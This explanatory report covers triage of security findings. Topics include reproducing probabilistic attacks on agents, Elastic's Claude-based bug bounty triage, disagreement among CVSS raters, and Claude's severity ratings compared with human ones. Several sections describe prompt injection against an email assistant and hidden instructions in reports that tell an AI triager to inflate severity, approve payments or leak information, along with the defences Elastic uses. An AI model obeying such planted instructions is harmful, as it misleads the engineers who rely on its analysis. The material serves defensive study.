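Reproduction guards against mistakes in the finder's set-up, such as a test account with access that no real user has. It is harder for agents than for ordinary software, because a failed attempt proves little. If the attack on the email assistant succeeds 15% of the time, a triager who tries it five times has a 44% chance of seeing it fail every time. The triager would need 19 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. The copy also has to run the same model version with the same permissions. If the vendor has updated the model since the test, the attack may stop working even though nobody tried to fix it.

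### Human review of the first rating

By this stage the finding has a first severity rating, often from the testing tool. Dheekonda and colleagues built a review step into Dreadnode's tool that lets a human operator correct the severity label and reclassify the result as a jailbreak, partial compliance, a refusal or an error. When the operator saves the change, the tool recalculates all its dashboard totals.

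Reclassifying findings can change those totals substantially. The trial's 85% success rate matches 573 findings out of 674 attacks, so it seems to include the 152 low-rated findings that appear to be refusals. If an operator reclassified all 152 as refusals and the tool stopped counting them, the rate would drop to 62%.

The recalculated dashboards reflect what Dheekonda and colleagues call "expert-reviewed ground truth" only for the findings an expert has reviewed. The whole trial took about three hours, but a reviewer spending five minutes on each of the 573 findings would need about 48. Until that review is finished, the totals mix human-checked and unchecked labels, and an approving security team that sees only the dashboard can't tell how many of each there are.

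### Finding an owner

A confirmed finding still has to reach someone who can fix it. Help Net Security's *Automation, AI agents or people?* (2026) reports on a poll of 200 senior security and technology leaders, conducted for ArmorCode, a security vendor. Their biggest worry was getting too many alerts that identify a weakness without showing whether anyone can reach the affected system, whether an attack is realistic, which business service depends on the system, or who should deal with the problem.

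Rob Chapman, an engineer at ArmorCode, suggests dividing the work three ways. Ordinary automation would handle repeatable, low-risk findings, including sending them to known owners. AI agents would investigate the harder ones and leave a trail that people can audit. People would make the consequential decisions, such as accepting a risk or granting an exception. This division makes sense for a company whose records show who owns each server, but a flaw in an agent may not have a single owner. With the email assistant, the vendor and the company each have something to fix, so the triager would probably have to open two tickets and might rate them differently.

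### Elastic's triage system

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* is an unusually detailed account of a triage system in daily use. Elastic, the software company behind the search engine Elasticsearch, pays outside researchers to report flaws through HackerOne, a bug bounty platform. Elastic received more than 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. A senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, so those reports would take roughly 700 to 1,400 hours.

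Elastic uses an AI agent to triage bug bounty reports, but the reports are about ordinary software, not agents. Elastic's experience with volume, bias and human review should still apply fairly well to findings about agents. Its experience with reproduction applies less well, because Elastic's products mostly behave the same way each time.

HackerOne's own AI screens reports first, and Elastic's system takes only those it marks as worth validating. The system then uses Claude to analyse each report in eight stages:

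1. Summarise what the researcher claims.
2. Decide whether the behaviour is a security flaw or a misunderstanding of the product.
3. Assess whether a realistic attacker could exploit it.
4. Check that Elastic maintains the product and still supports the version.
5. Score the flaw on CVSS version 3.1.
6. Judge whether the system can reproduce the flaw automatically.
7. Recommend reproducing the flaw, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking the researcher for more information.
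8. Re-examine the analysis for bias and for consistency with similar past reports.

Much of the second stage depends on knowledge that a general-purpose model lacks. For example, several Elastic features contact other servers by design, so a report about one of them is valid only if the researcher bypassed a security control or did something an ordinary user shouldn't be able to do. About 40% of the denial-of-service reports describe flooding a service with requests, which Elastic's programme excludes. Engineers wrote this knowledge into explicit rules. A company that deploys an agent would need similar rules, such as one that treats an assistant's ability to send email as a feature unless a stranger can direct it to do so.

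Elastic considers the third stage the most important. In this stage, the system has to identify the likely attacker and determine whether that person already has equivalent access and whether the flaw requires an unusual configuration. A flaw adds hardly any risk if only administrators can exploit it and it lets them do only what they can already do. These checks also work well for agents. Anyone with an email account could attack the email assistant, and such a person has no access to the company's files, so the finding is hard to dismiss.

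A separate reviewer, also running on Claude, then challenges the analysis. It reads the original report and sets its own CVSS score before it sees the first score. It also checks whether the first analysis applied Elastic's rules and whether it copied the researcher's language. It can agree, adjust the score or disagree, and if it disagrees, the system stops and passes both opinions to an engineer. In testing, the reviewer caught problems such as inflated scores and missed rules in roughly 15% of cases. Hiding the first score keeps the reviewer from anchoring on it, but doesn't protect against errors that both reviewers make because they run on the same family of model.

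If the analysis recommends reproduction, the system builds a temporary copy of the relevant products and follows the researcher's steps. About half of these attempts confirm the flaw. The others fail, often because the researcher tested an old version, or show that the product was working as intended. Elastic gives two figures for how many reports reach this stage, and they are hard to reconcile. One is about 30% of all reports, and the other is about 40% of those that pass analysis, which would be nearer 12% of the total. A typical report costs about $2.

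An engineer makes the final decision on every report. The system posts its analysis as an internal comment, and the engineer can accept or overrule it before anyone replies to the researcher or opens a ticket. Elastic's conclusion that the system's accuracy affects efficiency and not safety seems too strong, because the system rejects roughly 70% of reports without trying to reproduce them, and Elastic wants its engineers to decide in minutes. A real flaw among those rejections will be caught only if an engineer notices the mistake while reading an analysis that supports rejection.

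### Why 85% agreement can go with modest precision

The system matched the engineers' decisions on 85% of 764 reports with known outcomes. Elastic also published results for a sample of 300 reports that it used to refine the rules. Over five rounds of corrections, accuracy on that sample rose from 75% to 84%. Precision rose from 52% to 68%, so engineers had rejected nearly a third of the reports that the system accepted even after the corrections.

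Both figures can be right because most bug bounty reports aren't valid, and most of a system's agreement comes from rejecting them. Elastic doesn't give the mix of reports in its sample, so the next table uses numbers invented to match its results.

| | Engineers accepted | Engineers rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System accepted | 51 | 24 | 75 |
| System rejected | 24 | 201 | 225 |
| Total | 75 | 225 | 300 |

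The system and the engineers agree on 252 of the 300 reports (84%), but a system that rejected every report would agree with the engineers 75% of the time without finding any flaws. Of the 75 reports the system accepted, engineers had accepted only 51 (68%).

The gap between agreement and precision widens as the share of invalid reports grows. Suppose the system keeps the same error rates but only 30 of the 300 reports are valid. Agreement rises to 87%, because the system correctly rejects more invalid reports, while precision falls to about 41%. A team that tracked only agreement would think its system had improved.

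The 85% has other limitations. It measures agreement with past decisions, so a flaw that both the engineers and the system wrongly rejected counts as a success. Elastic also tuned its rules on its full history of 3,317 reports and doesn't say whether it excluded the 764 test reports. The company says that performance on new reports is what matters, but the system had been handling those for only several weeks when Elastic described it, too short a time for meaningful figures.

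Elastic also writes that the remaining 15% of reports go straight to the people best equipped to assess them. The system can't reliably pick out those reports, because it can't identify which of its recommendations an engineer would reject. It can send an engineer the reports on which its two reviewers disagree, but the reviewers will sometimes agree on a mistaken recommendation.

Tuning on a small sample proved misleading, because rules that worked on the 300 reports failed on some types of flaw when Elastic tried them on the full history. The system accepted too many injection reports and was too strict about cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run code in another user's browser. The most helpful change was to give the system engineers' past acceptance rate for each type of report, so that it would require more evidence where most claims had been false. Few companies have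 thousands of past findings about agents, and one that used acceptance rates from its ordinary software instead might doubt the wrong findings.

### Framing and hidden instructions

Elastic found that the way a report framed a flaw was the largest source of wrong triage, by people as well as by AI. If a researcher calls a flaw critical, the reader tends to assess it as critical and may never ask whether the attack's preconditions are realistic. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of the system adopted the report's language without checking it, so Elastic added checks for copied language to both the analysis and the second review. Elastic does not report how often the problem occurs now or how often its engineers make the same mistake, so its claim about people rests on experience.

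Triagers of agent findings face the same problem, since the testing tool attaches a label before they see the evidence. The tool marked the email assistant's finding "critical" because of a fixed rule about tool misuse, but a triager who doesn't know the rule may mistake the label for a considered opinion.

A report can also contain instructions aimed at the AI that reads it. Elastic considers this the most likely attack on its system, because anyone who can submit a report can try it. An attacker might use hidden text to tell the model to raise the severity, approve a payment, skip part of the analysis or reveal internal information. Elastic's main defence is to give the model very little power. The model can't post messages, pay researchers or open tickets, and it never holds the password-like token for HackerOne. A separate program collects its output and shows it to an engineer. Each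 analysis runs on a new virtual machine that shuts down within 30 minutes, and reproduction runs on a different machine.

These measures limit what a hijacked model can do directly, but it could still write a misleading analysis for the engineer to read. The second reviewer may catch that, although it reads the same report and could be tricked the same way. Someone might also submit many reports designed to shift the system's judgement gradually. Elastic's system is safe from this for now because it doesn't learn from new reports. However, Elastic plans to feed engineers' decisions back into its calibration data, which would let such an attacker influence the system if engineers approved some of the planted reports.

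The danger is greater for findings about agents. A complete record of a successful prompt injection must include the planted text, which has already made at least one language model follow its instructions. A team that uses an LLM judge or an AI triager on such records gives it hostile input every time, even if everyone who submits findings is honest.

### When there isn't enough time to check everything

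Triage queues reflect a judgment about whether it is worse to accept a false report or reject a real one. Ellis (2026), in *Needle problem?*, describes the principle behind the queues at Bugcrowd, a bug bounty company whose triage system he helped build. A false report wastes an hour of someone's time. Rejecting a real one means missing the flaw, losing the researcher's goodwill, and perhaps suffering much greater harm if the next person to find the flaw doesn't report it. Bugcrowd therefore gave every plausible report the benefit of the doubt. Ellis still thinks the principle is right, but says it stops working when AI can produce huge numbers of plausible but wrong reports.

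Ellis cites figures from a conference talk about Microsoft's queue. Reports had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month. The share with nothing to fix had peaked at 42% and then fallen to 24%, but that still left about 2,400 such reports a month. An engineer needed at least an hour to establish that a reported problem didn't exist, so these were enough to occupy about 15 engineers full time. When Microsoft received 1,000 reports a month, even a 42% rate would have meant only 420 reports with nothing to fix.

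Some people have instead become stricter about accepting reports. After past mistakes, the open source maintainer who writes Adventures in Nodeland now challenges reports repeatedly before accepting them, and would rather push back too hard than accept another false one. This saves time, but someone who has found a real flaw may lose patience and give up.

Nearly half of security teams at organisations with 5,000 or more employees close findings or lower their priority without fully verifying them, and they blame lack of time, according to a ProjectDiscovery survey published in November 2026 and covered in Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings*. Most large organisations in the survey had more than a thousand untriaged findings, and about a quarter had more than ten thousand.

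ProjectDiscovery sells security testing tools and gains if buyers believe their teams can't cope. Its earlier survey, from April (ProjectDiscovery, 2026), found that two-thirds of security practitioners spend more than half their time validating findings by hand, and the company's chief executive used it to argue for tools that deliver evidence instead of noise. Both surveys rely on self-reports. The November question also combines lowering the priority of an unchecked finding with closing it. Lowering the priority may be reasonable if the affected system is unimportant, and it keeps the finding on the list, while closing the finding removes it from view.

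Among teams that skip full verification, 57% said at least three in four of the findings they do check are real. Help Net Security infers there is little reason to think the unchecked ones are noise, but that may go too far, because teams short of time presumably check the most convincing findings first. Even if unchecked findings were real only half as often, a backlog of a thousand would still contain several hundred real flaws.

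Teams that take findings from five or more sources were nearly twice as likely to close findings without full verification as teams with one or two. Seven in ten respondents use at least three sources, such as scanners, bug bounties and customer reports, and each source describes the same flaw a little differently. Teams cope by trusting one tool above the others, and findings that appear only in the others can go unread. A company that adds automated red teaming of its agents to its existing scanners adds another source, whose findings look different from the rest.

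Just over a third of respondents said AI was helping them triage faster, while nearly half said it was adding to their backlog. Half thought hiring more people wouldn't solve the problem. More than half of security leaders said their teams closed or deferred findings they hadn't fully checked, compared with about a third of the practitioners who do the checking. Practitioners may be less willing to admit this, or may count a quick look as verification when their managers don't.

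## How far security professionals agree on severity

A reviewer can correct the severity label that a tool gives a finding, but a second reviewer might choose a different one. In a survey of 196 people who use CVSS at work, two people who rated the same software flaw chose the same severity level only about 41% of the time on average. Nearly all the evidence on agreement concerns ordinary software. One study had several people rate threats to AI agents and found much higher agreement, but under conditions that triage teams rarely have.

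### Measures of agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of cases in which two raters give the same level. Agreement within one level also counts ratings that are one level apart, such as medium and high. Both measures are easy to understand, but they include matches that happen by chance. Two people who each rate 90% of findings "medium" without reading them will agree at least 81% of the time.

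Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would match if each kept the same mix of severity levels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

In *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they run, two raters scored seven mechanisms on a four-point scale. They matched on five (71%) and were one step apart on the other two. Their kappa was 0.53, which implies that they would have matched about 39% of the time by chance. Their agreement was therefore 33 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 61.

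Weighted kappa gives partial credit when raters nearly agree. On a four-point scale, a one-step disagreement counts a third as much as the largest possible disagreement under linear weights, and a ninth as much under quadratic weights. The same seven pairs of ratings give 0.63 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, so a kappa is hard to interpret without knowing the weighting. Kappa can also shift a lot in a small sample, and if the two raters had agreed on one more mechanism, the quadratic figure would have risen to 0.87.

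Two other measures appear below. Krippendorff's alpha is similar to kappa but works for any number of raters. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rated.

Agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared an expert ranking of risks with a large collection of reported incidents. The experts put prompt injection first, with an uncertainty range of first to second, but it came twelfth in the incident data, with a range of fourth to eighteenth. Across 17 risks, the weighted kappa between the two rankings was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the match could be due to chance. The experts may still be right, because incident records miss attacks that nobody noticed.

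### Which questions raters answer differently

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who were using CVSS at the time, half of whom considered themselves advanced or expert. The survey ran in winter 2020/21 and used CVSS version 3.1. It covered eight flaws, each presented in a short description. One group of 97 participants scored four of them, and the other 99 participants scored the remaining four.

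The researchers consulted three experienced raters and surveyed 18 more, then picked common types of flaw and three metrics that raters often argue about: attack vector, user interaction and scope (a version 3.1 metric for whether the harm spreads beyond the vulnerable component). Two of the eight tasks were borderline cases, where the flaw could help an attacker but does no damage alone. One was a missing protection on a cookie, and the other was a server that reveals its version number.

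The counts in the table come from *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, which the researchers published with the paper. Finn's coefficient compares the spread of the answers with the spread expected if raters picked every value equally often. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random answers.

| Metric | Flaw | Answers | Finn's coefficient | FIRST's guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Chrome, malicious image in a PDF | 70 network, 29 local | 0.33 | Network |
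| Attack vector | Acrobat, malicious PDF | 59 local, 39 network, 1 physical | 0.21 | Local |
| Attack vector | Banking app, intercepted connection | 66 network, 29 adjacent, 4 local | 0.75 | Network |
| User interaction | Reflected cross-site scripting | 73 required, 24 none | 0.25 | Required |
| User interaction | Stored cross-site scripting | 57 required, 40 none | 0.02 | Required |
| Scope | Each of the two cross-site scripting flaws | 59 unchanged, 38 changed | 0.04 | Changed |
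| Scope | SQL injection | 63 unchanged, 34 changed | 0.08 | Unchanged |
| Scope | Acrobat | 60 unchanged, 39 changed | 0.04 | Unchanged |
| Scope | Chrome | 62 unchanged, 37 changed | 0.05 | Unchanged |

The banking app's raters were split almost as badly as the others. Its coefficient is higher because "network" and "adjacent" are one step apart on the scale, while "network" and "local" are two steps apart.

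Of the two cross-site scripting flaws, the reflected one requires the victim to click a crafted link, while the stored one lets malicious code on a page run for anyone who visits. FIRST counts that visit as user interaction, but 40 of the 97 raters did not.

Raters split roughly 60 to 40 on Scope regardless of the flaw, and one participant compared asking ten people about it to tossing ten coins. For both cross-site scripting flaws, most raters chose the value that FIRST's guidance treats as wrong, so a team deciding by majority vote would have chosen it too.

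CVSS version 4.0 has since dropped the scope metric and divided required user interaction into passive and active. These changes may have reduced some of these disagreements. Others may have shifted to where the vulnerable system ends and subsequent systems begin, which raters now have to decide.

### From answers to severity levels

Of the 97 ratings for the reflected cross-site scripting flaw, 3 were none, 3 low, 49 medium, 31 high and 11 critical. The probability that two randomly chosen raters agree is the number of matching pairs divided by the number of possible pairs. There are 97 × 96 ÷ 2 = 4,656 possible pairs, and a level with n raters contains n × (n − 1) ÷ 2 matching pairs.

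- **Same level:** 3 + 3 + 1,176 + 465 + 55 = 1,702 pairs, or 37%.
- **One level apart:** (3 × 3) + (3 × 49) + (49 × 31) + (31 × 11) = 2,016 pairs, or 43%.
- **Within one level:** 1,702 + 2,016 = 3,718 pairs, or 80%.

In most of the remaining 938 pairs, one person had rated the flaw medium and the other critical.

Raters chose values for the eight base metrics of CVSS version 3.1, and a copy of FIRST's calculator built into the survey computed the severity score from them. Their disagreement therefore comes from how they assessed the flaw, not from different ideas of what "high" means. This isn't always true, because a rater can pick metric values to reach a score they already have in mind. One participant admitted to picking an arbitrary attack vector to force a low score.

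For this flaw, the answers about harm affect the score more than the three metrics the researchers concentrated on. The official answers in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, give a score of 6.1 (medium). Raising the loss of confidentiality and integrity from low to high, and changing nothing else, gives 9.3 (critical). Also changing scope to "unchanged" lowers the score to 8.1 (high). On confidentiality, 35 raters answered high, 48 low and 14 none.

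Part of that spread may come from different assumptions about the attack. Under FIRST's guidance for version 3.1, raters should assess a reasonable worst case, but 121 of 196 participants said they usually assess a realistic scenario. Many also lacked information, and participants left 67 comments about missing context on the harm metrics, compared with 20 on attack vector, user interaction and scope combined.

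The next table shows the same pair calculation for all eight tasks. The reference level comes from the NVD or from FIRST's worked examples. The last column uses a follow-up survey in which some participants rated a flaw again.

| Flaw | Reference level | Raters who matched it | Two raters, same level | Two raters, within one level | Same rater, nine months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflected cross-site scripting | Medium | 51% | 37% | 80% | – |
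| Stored cross-site scripting | Medium | 45% | 36% | 84% | 59% |
| SQL injection | High | 54% | 39% | 89% | – |
| Server reveals its version | Medium | 70% | 51% | 78% | 66% |
| Acrobat | High | 66% | 50% | 93% | 56% |
| Chrome | High | 65% | 47% | 87% | – |
| Banking app | High | 41% | 37% | 87% | – |
| Missing cookie protection | Medium | 46% | 32% | 77% | 44% |

Ratings of the same flaw fall within one level of each other 84% of the time on average, which is close to the rate expected by chance. Two ratings drawn from the whole pool of 784, regardless of flaw, are that close about 82% of the time. Exact agreement is 41% for ratings of the same flaw and 35% for ratings drawn from the pool, equivalent to a kappa of about 0.09.

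This kappa is probably lower than a team would get on its everyday queue. Every flaw in the survey has a reference level of medium or high, and raters would presumably agree more often on flaws that are plainly trivial or catastrophic. Participants also worked alone from a few sentences, whereas at work 55% of them have their scores reviewed always or often, and a typical assessment involves three people. The result is still worrying for difficult findings in the middle of the scale, which often decide whether a release goes ahead.

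### The same raters nine months later

In autumn 2021, Wunder and colleagues asked participants to rate two of their original flaws again, mixed with two they hadn't seen. Of the 59 who replied, 68% gave a different severity from their first rating. That figure must count everyone who changed at least one of the two ratings, because only 51 of the 118 repeat ratings (43%) changed. FAU's *Consistency of CVSS*, a summary from the university that led the research, reports that 35% to 55% of ratings changed, depending on the flaw, which is a better guide to how often a single rating changes.

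Of the ratings that changed, 27 went up and 24 went down, so the participants hadn't become clearly stricter or more lenient as a group. Nobody had given them new information about the flaws.

When people rated these four flaws again, they chose the same severity level as before 57% of the time, while two different people chose the same level about 42% of the time. Much of the apparent disagreement between colleagues may therefore come from individuals rating inconsistently, and two raters who disagree may not have settled views.

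### What predicted a rater's answers

Wunder and colleagues also found that years of working with CVSS did not predict how many of the disputed metrics a rater answered as FIRST's guidance recommends. Raters' own assessments of their expertise and of their knowledge of the documentation did not predict this either, and using an online calculator or a company's internal documents made no detectable difference.

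Participants who used FIRST's documents during assessments did better, and so did those who correctly answered seven test questions about cases in those documents. Actual knowledge of the rules thus mattered more than perceived knowledge. About 30% of participants had never consulted the documentation.

Attending FIRST's training course had no visible effect, but only about a dozen participants had taken it, too few to reveal a moderate benefit. The paper is inconsistent about how views on adapting the base score relate to performance. According to the text, people who think the score should not be adapted did better, but the regression table shows better results for those who favour adapting it.

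All the factors together explained only about 12% of the variation in performance. Wunder and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency has more to do with the metrics and their documentation than with the people using them. That is plausible for the scope metric, but the follow-up results suggest that some of the unexplained variation is noise, which better documentation might reduce but wouldn't remove.

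### Conflicting scores in public databases

Professionals who rate flaws for public databases sometimes give similar flaws different scores. In *The Flaw Within*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) examined 124,034 entries in the NVD, using data up to March 2023. They grouped entries with similar descriptions and looked for different scores within each group. About one entry in ten (12,866) belonged to a group with inconsistent scores. Even among the 2,234 groups with identical descriptions, 528 contained conflicting scores.

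Some of these conflicts were mistakes in scoring. In one group, the descriptions said the attacker had to persuade a user to click a link, but two of the entries recorded no user interaction. Others were mistakes in the descriptions. The paper opens with three entries for flaws in a Hewlett Packard Enterprise backup product, which have identical descriptions but scores of 5.5, 7.5 and 9.8. When Zhang, Cai and colleagues read the underlying reports, they found three different flaws, all scored correctly. Someone had apparently copied the first description into the other two entries. The grouping software also made errors, and was 79% accurate on a sample the researchers had sorted by hand. The one-in-ten figure is therefore a count of suspicious entries, and nobody knows how many of them have a wrong rating.

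The NVD sometimes shows two scores for one flaw, its own and one from the vendor or another authorised body, which allows a more direct comparison. Miranda, Coutinho and colleagues (2025) collected such pairs on July 28, 2024, for *Contextual CVSS Scoring Accounting for Vulnerability Batches*. Of 34,557 flaws with two scores published since 2015, the sources differed on at least one metric for 22,646 (66%). The share was 55% for flaws from 2021 and 72% for those from 2023. When the sources differed, it was usually on a single metric, most often the loss of availability.

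Agreement with the NVD varied greatly by source. Cisco gave the same score in 56% of cases and GitHub in 34%. VulDB, a vulnerability database, matched in only 3%, and in 95% the NVD's score was higher. VulDB and the NVD must be applying the scale differently, because random error can't produce such a lopsided gap.

Many conflicting severity scores can all be right because they describe different situations. The NVD scored the Log4Shell flaw at 10, the worst case. One maker of software licensing tools scored the same flaw at 8.6 in a product where the attacker needs a valid certificate, and at 9.5 in another product where the attacker doesn't need one.

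The 66% may also overstate how often a vendor and the NVD disagree, because a vendor has more reason to submit a second score when it objects to the first. Siemens's figures fit this explanation. Its scores matched the NVD's for 57% of the flaws for which the NVD displays both scores, but for 69% of all flaws in Siemens's security advisories.

Context can't explain every conflict. In *Who to Trust?*, an undated analysis whose latest example is from 2023, Baines checked scores for two types of web flaw that always require user interaction. The NVD's primary scores, nearly all of them from NIST's analysts, were wrong about this in 1.1% of cases, and the secondary scores in 15%. Baines works for VulnCheck, which sells corrected scores, but the check is simple for anyone to repeat. In Wunder's survey, by contrast, 41% of raters gave the wrong answer for stored cross-site scripting. A team that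 applies one rule every day can evidently be very consistent on that question.

### Evidence for higher agreement

Miranda and colleagues write that experts and non-experts typically agree closely on CVSS scores, but the work they cite in support, by Allodi, Massacci and others, measured something different.

*Measuring the accuracy of software vulnerability assessments* (Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues, 2020) compared participants' ratings of software flaws with reference ratings from FIRST's expert group. The 73 participants were 35 computer science students, 19 security students and 19 security professionals. After an introductory lecture on CVSS version 3, each had 90 minutes to rate 30 flaws using short descriptions and a scoring guide.

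Participants' severity scores differed only slightly from the reference, and very large errors on a metric were rare. But on some metrics, between 30% and 60% of answers were wrong, depending on the group. Errors on separate metrics can cancel each other in the final score. For example, participants tended to misjudge attack complexity in one direction and user interaction in the other.

Raters who usually match a reference answer can still often disagree with each other. If two people each give the reference answer 70% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated, they'll agree with each other only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

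Differences in the design also favoured Allodi's participants. They had all just heard the same lecture and were working from the same guide. The flaws they rated were chosen at random from 100 that FIRST's group had used in developing the standard, whereas Wunder and colleagues looked for cases that cause arguments. Allodi and colleagues left out scope because even the designers of CVSS had trouble identifying its correct value. In other respects, their test was harder than real work. An earlier version of the paper, *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments* (2018), points out that an engineer would normally have more than a description to go on, and treats the accuracy figures as a worst case.

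Security knowledge clearly helped Allodi's participants, but professionals with a median of six years in the field did no better than security students, except on user interaction. Among the professionals, extra years of experience reduced errors on only two of the seven metrics, while Wunder and colleagues found no effect of years spent using CVSS. Basic security knowledge therefore seems to help a good deal, and further experience much less.

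Two older papers by Allodi and Massacci (2013, 2014) examine whether severity scores predict attacks. The 2013 paper, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, compared NVD scores with records of exploits, including those used in real attacks. Neither paper measures how far raters agree, so they don't contradict Wunder's findings.

### Ratings of agent flaws

*Beyond the Mandate*, the study of threats to an AI payment protocol, appears to be the only published work in which several people independently rated the severity of security threats to agents. Eight participants from universities and industry scored 25 of the 48 threats. All eight rated five of the threats, and four people rated each of the other 20, for a total of 120 ratings. The participants answered the CVSS 4.0 and AIVSS questions, and the researchers computed the severity bands from their answers.

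Two raters reached the same band 92% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80. Participants also matched the band of the researcher who had first scored the threats in 111 of 120 ratings. This is far better than the result for ordinary software in Wunder's survey, but there are several reasons not to expect it in triage:

- The participants rated written threats from a catalogue and not raw findings with logs to interpret.
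- The questionnaire told them which system design to assume, which removed most of the doubt about context.
- They practised on two examples before they started.
- Few of the catalogue's threats reached the high band under that version of AIVSS. When most items belong in one or two bands, raters can answer many questions differently and still end up in the same band.

The estimate is also uncertain because there were so few threats, with a 95% interval for alpha of 0.52 to 0.98. The researchers' preferred statistic, Gwet's AC2, was 0.98, but they used quadratic weights, which count a one-band disagreement as almost full agreement.

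Agreement was much lower in two studies from neighbouring fields. In *MedSkillAudit* (2026), two experts graded 75 add-on skills for medical research agents without first agreeing on examples of what each grade meant. They gave the same grade to 37% of the skills, with a weighted kappa of 0.27. They were judging general quality, so the result doesn't measure agreement on security ratings, but the skills are much closer to real agent components than a list of threats is.

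In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated an AI system's responses about mental health. For severity of potential harm, the intraclass correlation was 0.19, so less than a fifth of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the responses. The experts disagreed systematically because they held different views of what an AI system should do for someone in distress. Security raters might similarly disagree about how much an agent should do without asking, in which case averaging their scores would hide the disagreement.

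The software evidence is therefore the best available guide for raw findings about agents, and some of it applies closely. The attack on the invented email assistant resembles stored cross-site scripting because in both cases the attacker plants text and waits for it to reach the victim. People rating the attack on the assistant have to decide whether an employee who asks for a summary has taken part in it. That decision alone determines whether CVSS rates the flaw high or medium. If raters split on it as Wunder's participants did on stored cross-site scripting, two of them would reach the same severity only about half the time, even if they agreed on everything else.

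This split is partly avoidable, because someone can look up whether the assistant reads mail unprompted and which files it can open. But knowing these facts doesn't make the scoring easy. *Estimating the Assessment Difficulty of CVSS Environmental Metrics*, by Allodi, Massacci and others, describes an experiment in which 29 master's students adjusted scores to fit particular networks. They found this significantly harder when the network was divided into segments than when it was flat. An agent with different permissions for mail, files and payments is likely to be similarly hard to score.

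## How AI severity ratings compare with human ones

The most detailed public comparison of AI and human severity ratings comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source code for security flaws. These flaws are in ordinary software, not AI agents, but the programme is still useful because it records up to three ratings of the same flaw, from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer.

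The published figures comparing Claude's severity ratings with human ones differ, but they can both be true because they describe different findings and different raters. In April 2026, human reviewers gave exactly the same rating as Claude on 89% of reports. In September figures for another set of findings, Claude had rated more than 90% high or critical, while maintainers rated only about half of them that high.

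### How Anthropic collects the ratings

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) give a model a program's source code in an isolated environment and ask it to find a vulnerability. The model reads the code, runs the program to test its suspicions and writes a report with steps for reproducing the flaw. Another copy of the model then judges whether the flaw is real and worth pursuing, which removes many trivial flaws.

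Anthropic passes many of the remaining reports to six security firms. A firm tries to reproduce each reported flaw, decides whether it is real, rates its severity and writes a report for the maintainer. Other findings go to the maintainer without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainer asked for all findings.

Anthropic defines severity as the assessor's rating of impact, on the usual four levels. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), Claude rates a finding when it first analyses it, before any outside review. A finding has a firm's rating only if a firm has reviewed it, and a maintainer's rating only if the maintainer gives one, usually in a published security advisory.

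Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report. Each entry includes a cryptographic hash of a record that contains the ratings known at the time. If Anthropic later changed Claude's rating in that record, the hash would no longer match.

### The figures from April to November

The April figure covered 198 reports. Contractors gave the same severity rating as Claude on 89% of them and came within one level on 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if this agreement held for the findings nobody had reviewed, Claude had found over a thousand more critical-severity flaws and thousands more high-severity ones.

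A larger review followed in May. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from the six firms, had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202:

- 165 (9%) were not valid.
- 493 (28%) were real, but the reviewers rated them medium or low.
- 1,094 (62%) were real, and the reviewers confirmed them as high or critical.

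Anthropic applied the last percentage to all 6,202 findings that Claude had rated high or critical. It estimated that nearly 3,900 of them truly were, about 2,300 fewer than Claude had rated that way.

Echo, a software supply chain security company, compared ratings for the 27 findings that had CVE numbers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* reports that Claude's ratings differed from those of maintainers and independent CVSS scorers on 14 of the 27, with 13 too high and one too low. Claude had rated eight of the flaws critical, and only one kept that rating.

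The September figures come from VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at ledger entries with ratings from both Claude and the maintainer. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Garrity doesn't give the number of entries, but it was probably quite small, because maintainers usually publish a rating with the fix and the ledger then contained only 202 fixed findings.

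By November 2, when Anthropic (2026) last updated its dashboard, Claude had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 (94.2%) as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629 flaws. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports directly, so for nearly two-thirds of those reports, the maintainer was the first person outside Anthropic to judge the flaw's severity.

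The dashboard also compares Claude's ratings with the firms' ratings for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

The two ratings matched exactly for 88.0% of findings and were within one level of each other for 97.9%. Both raters used "high" for most findings, so they would have matched about 46% of the time by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.78. Claude gave the higher rating in three-quarters of the disagreements.

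### Why the figures differ

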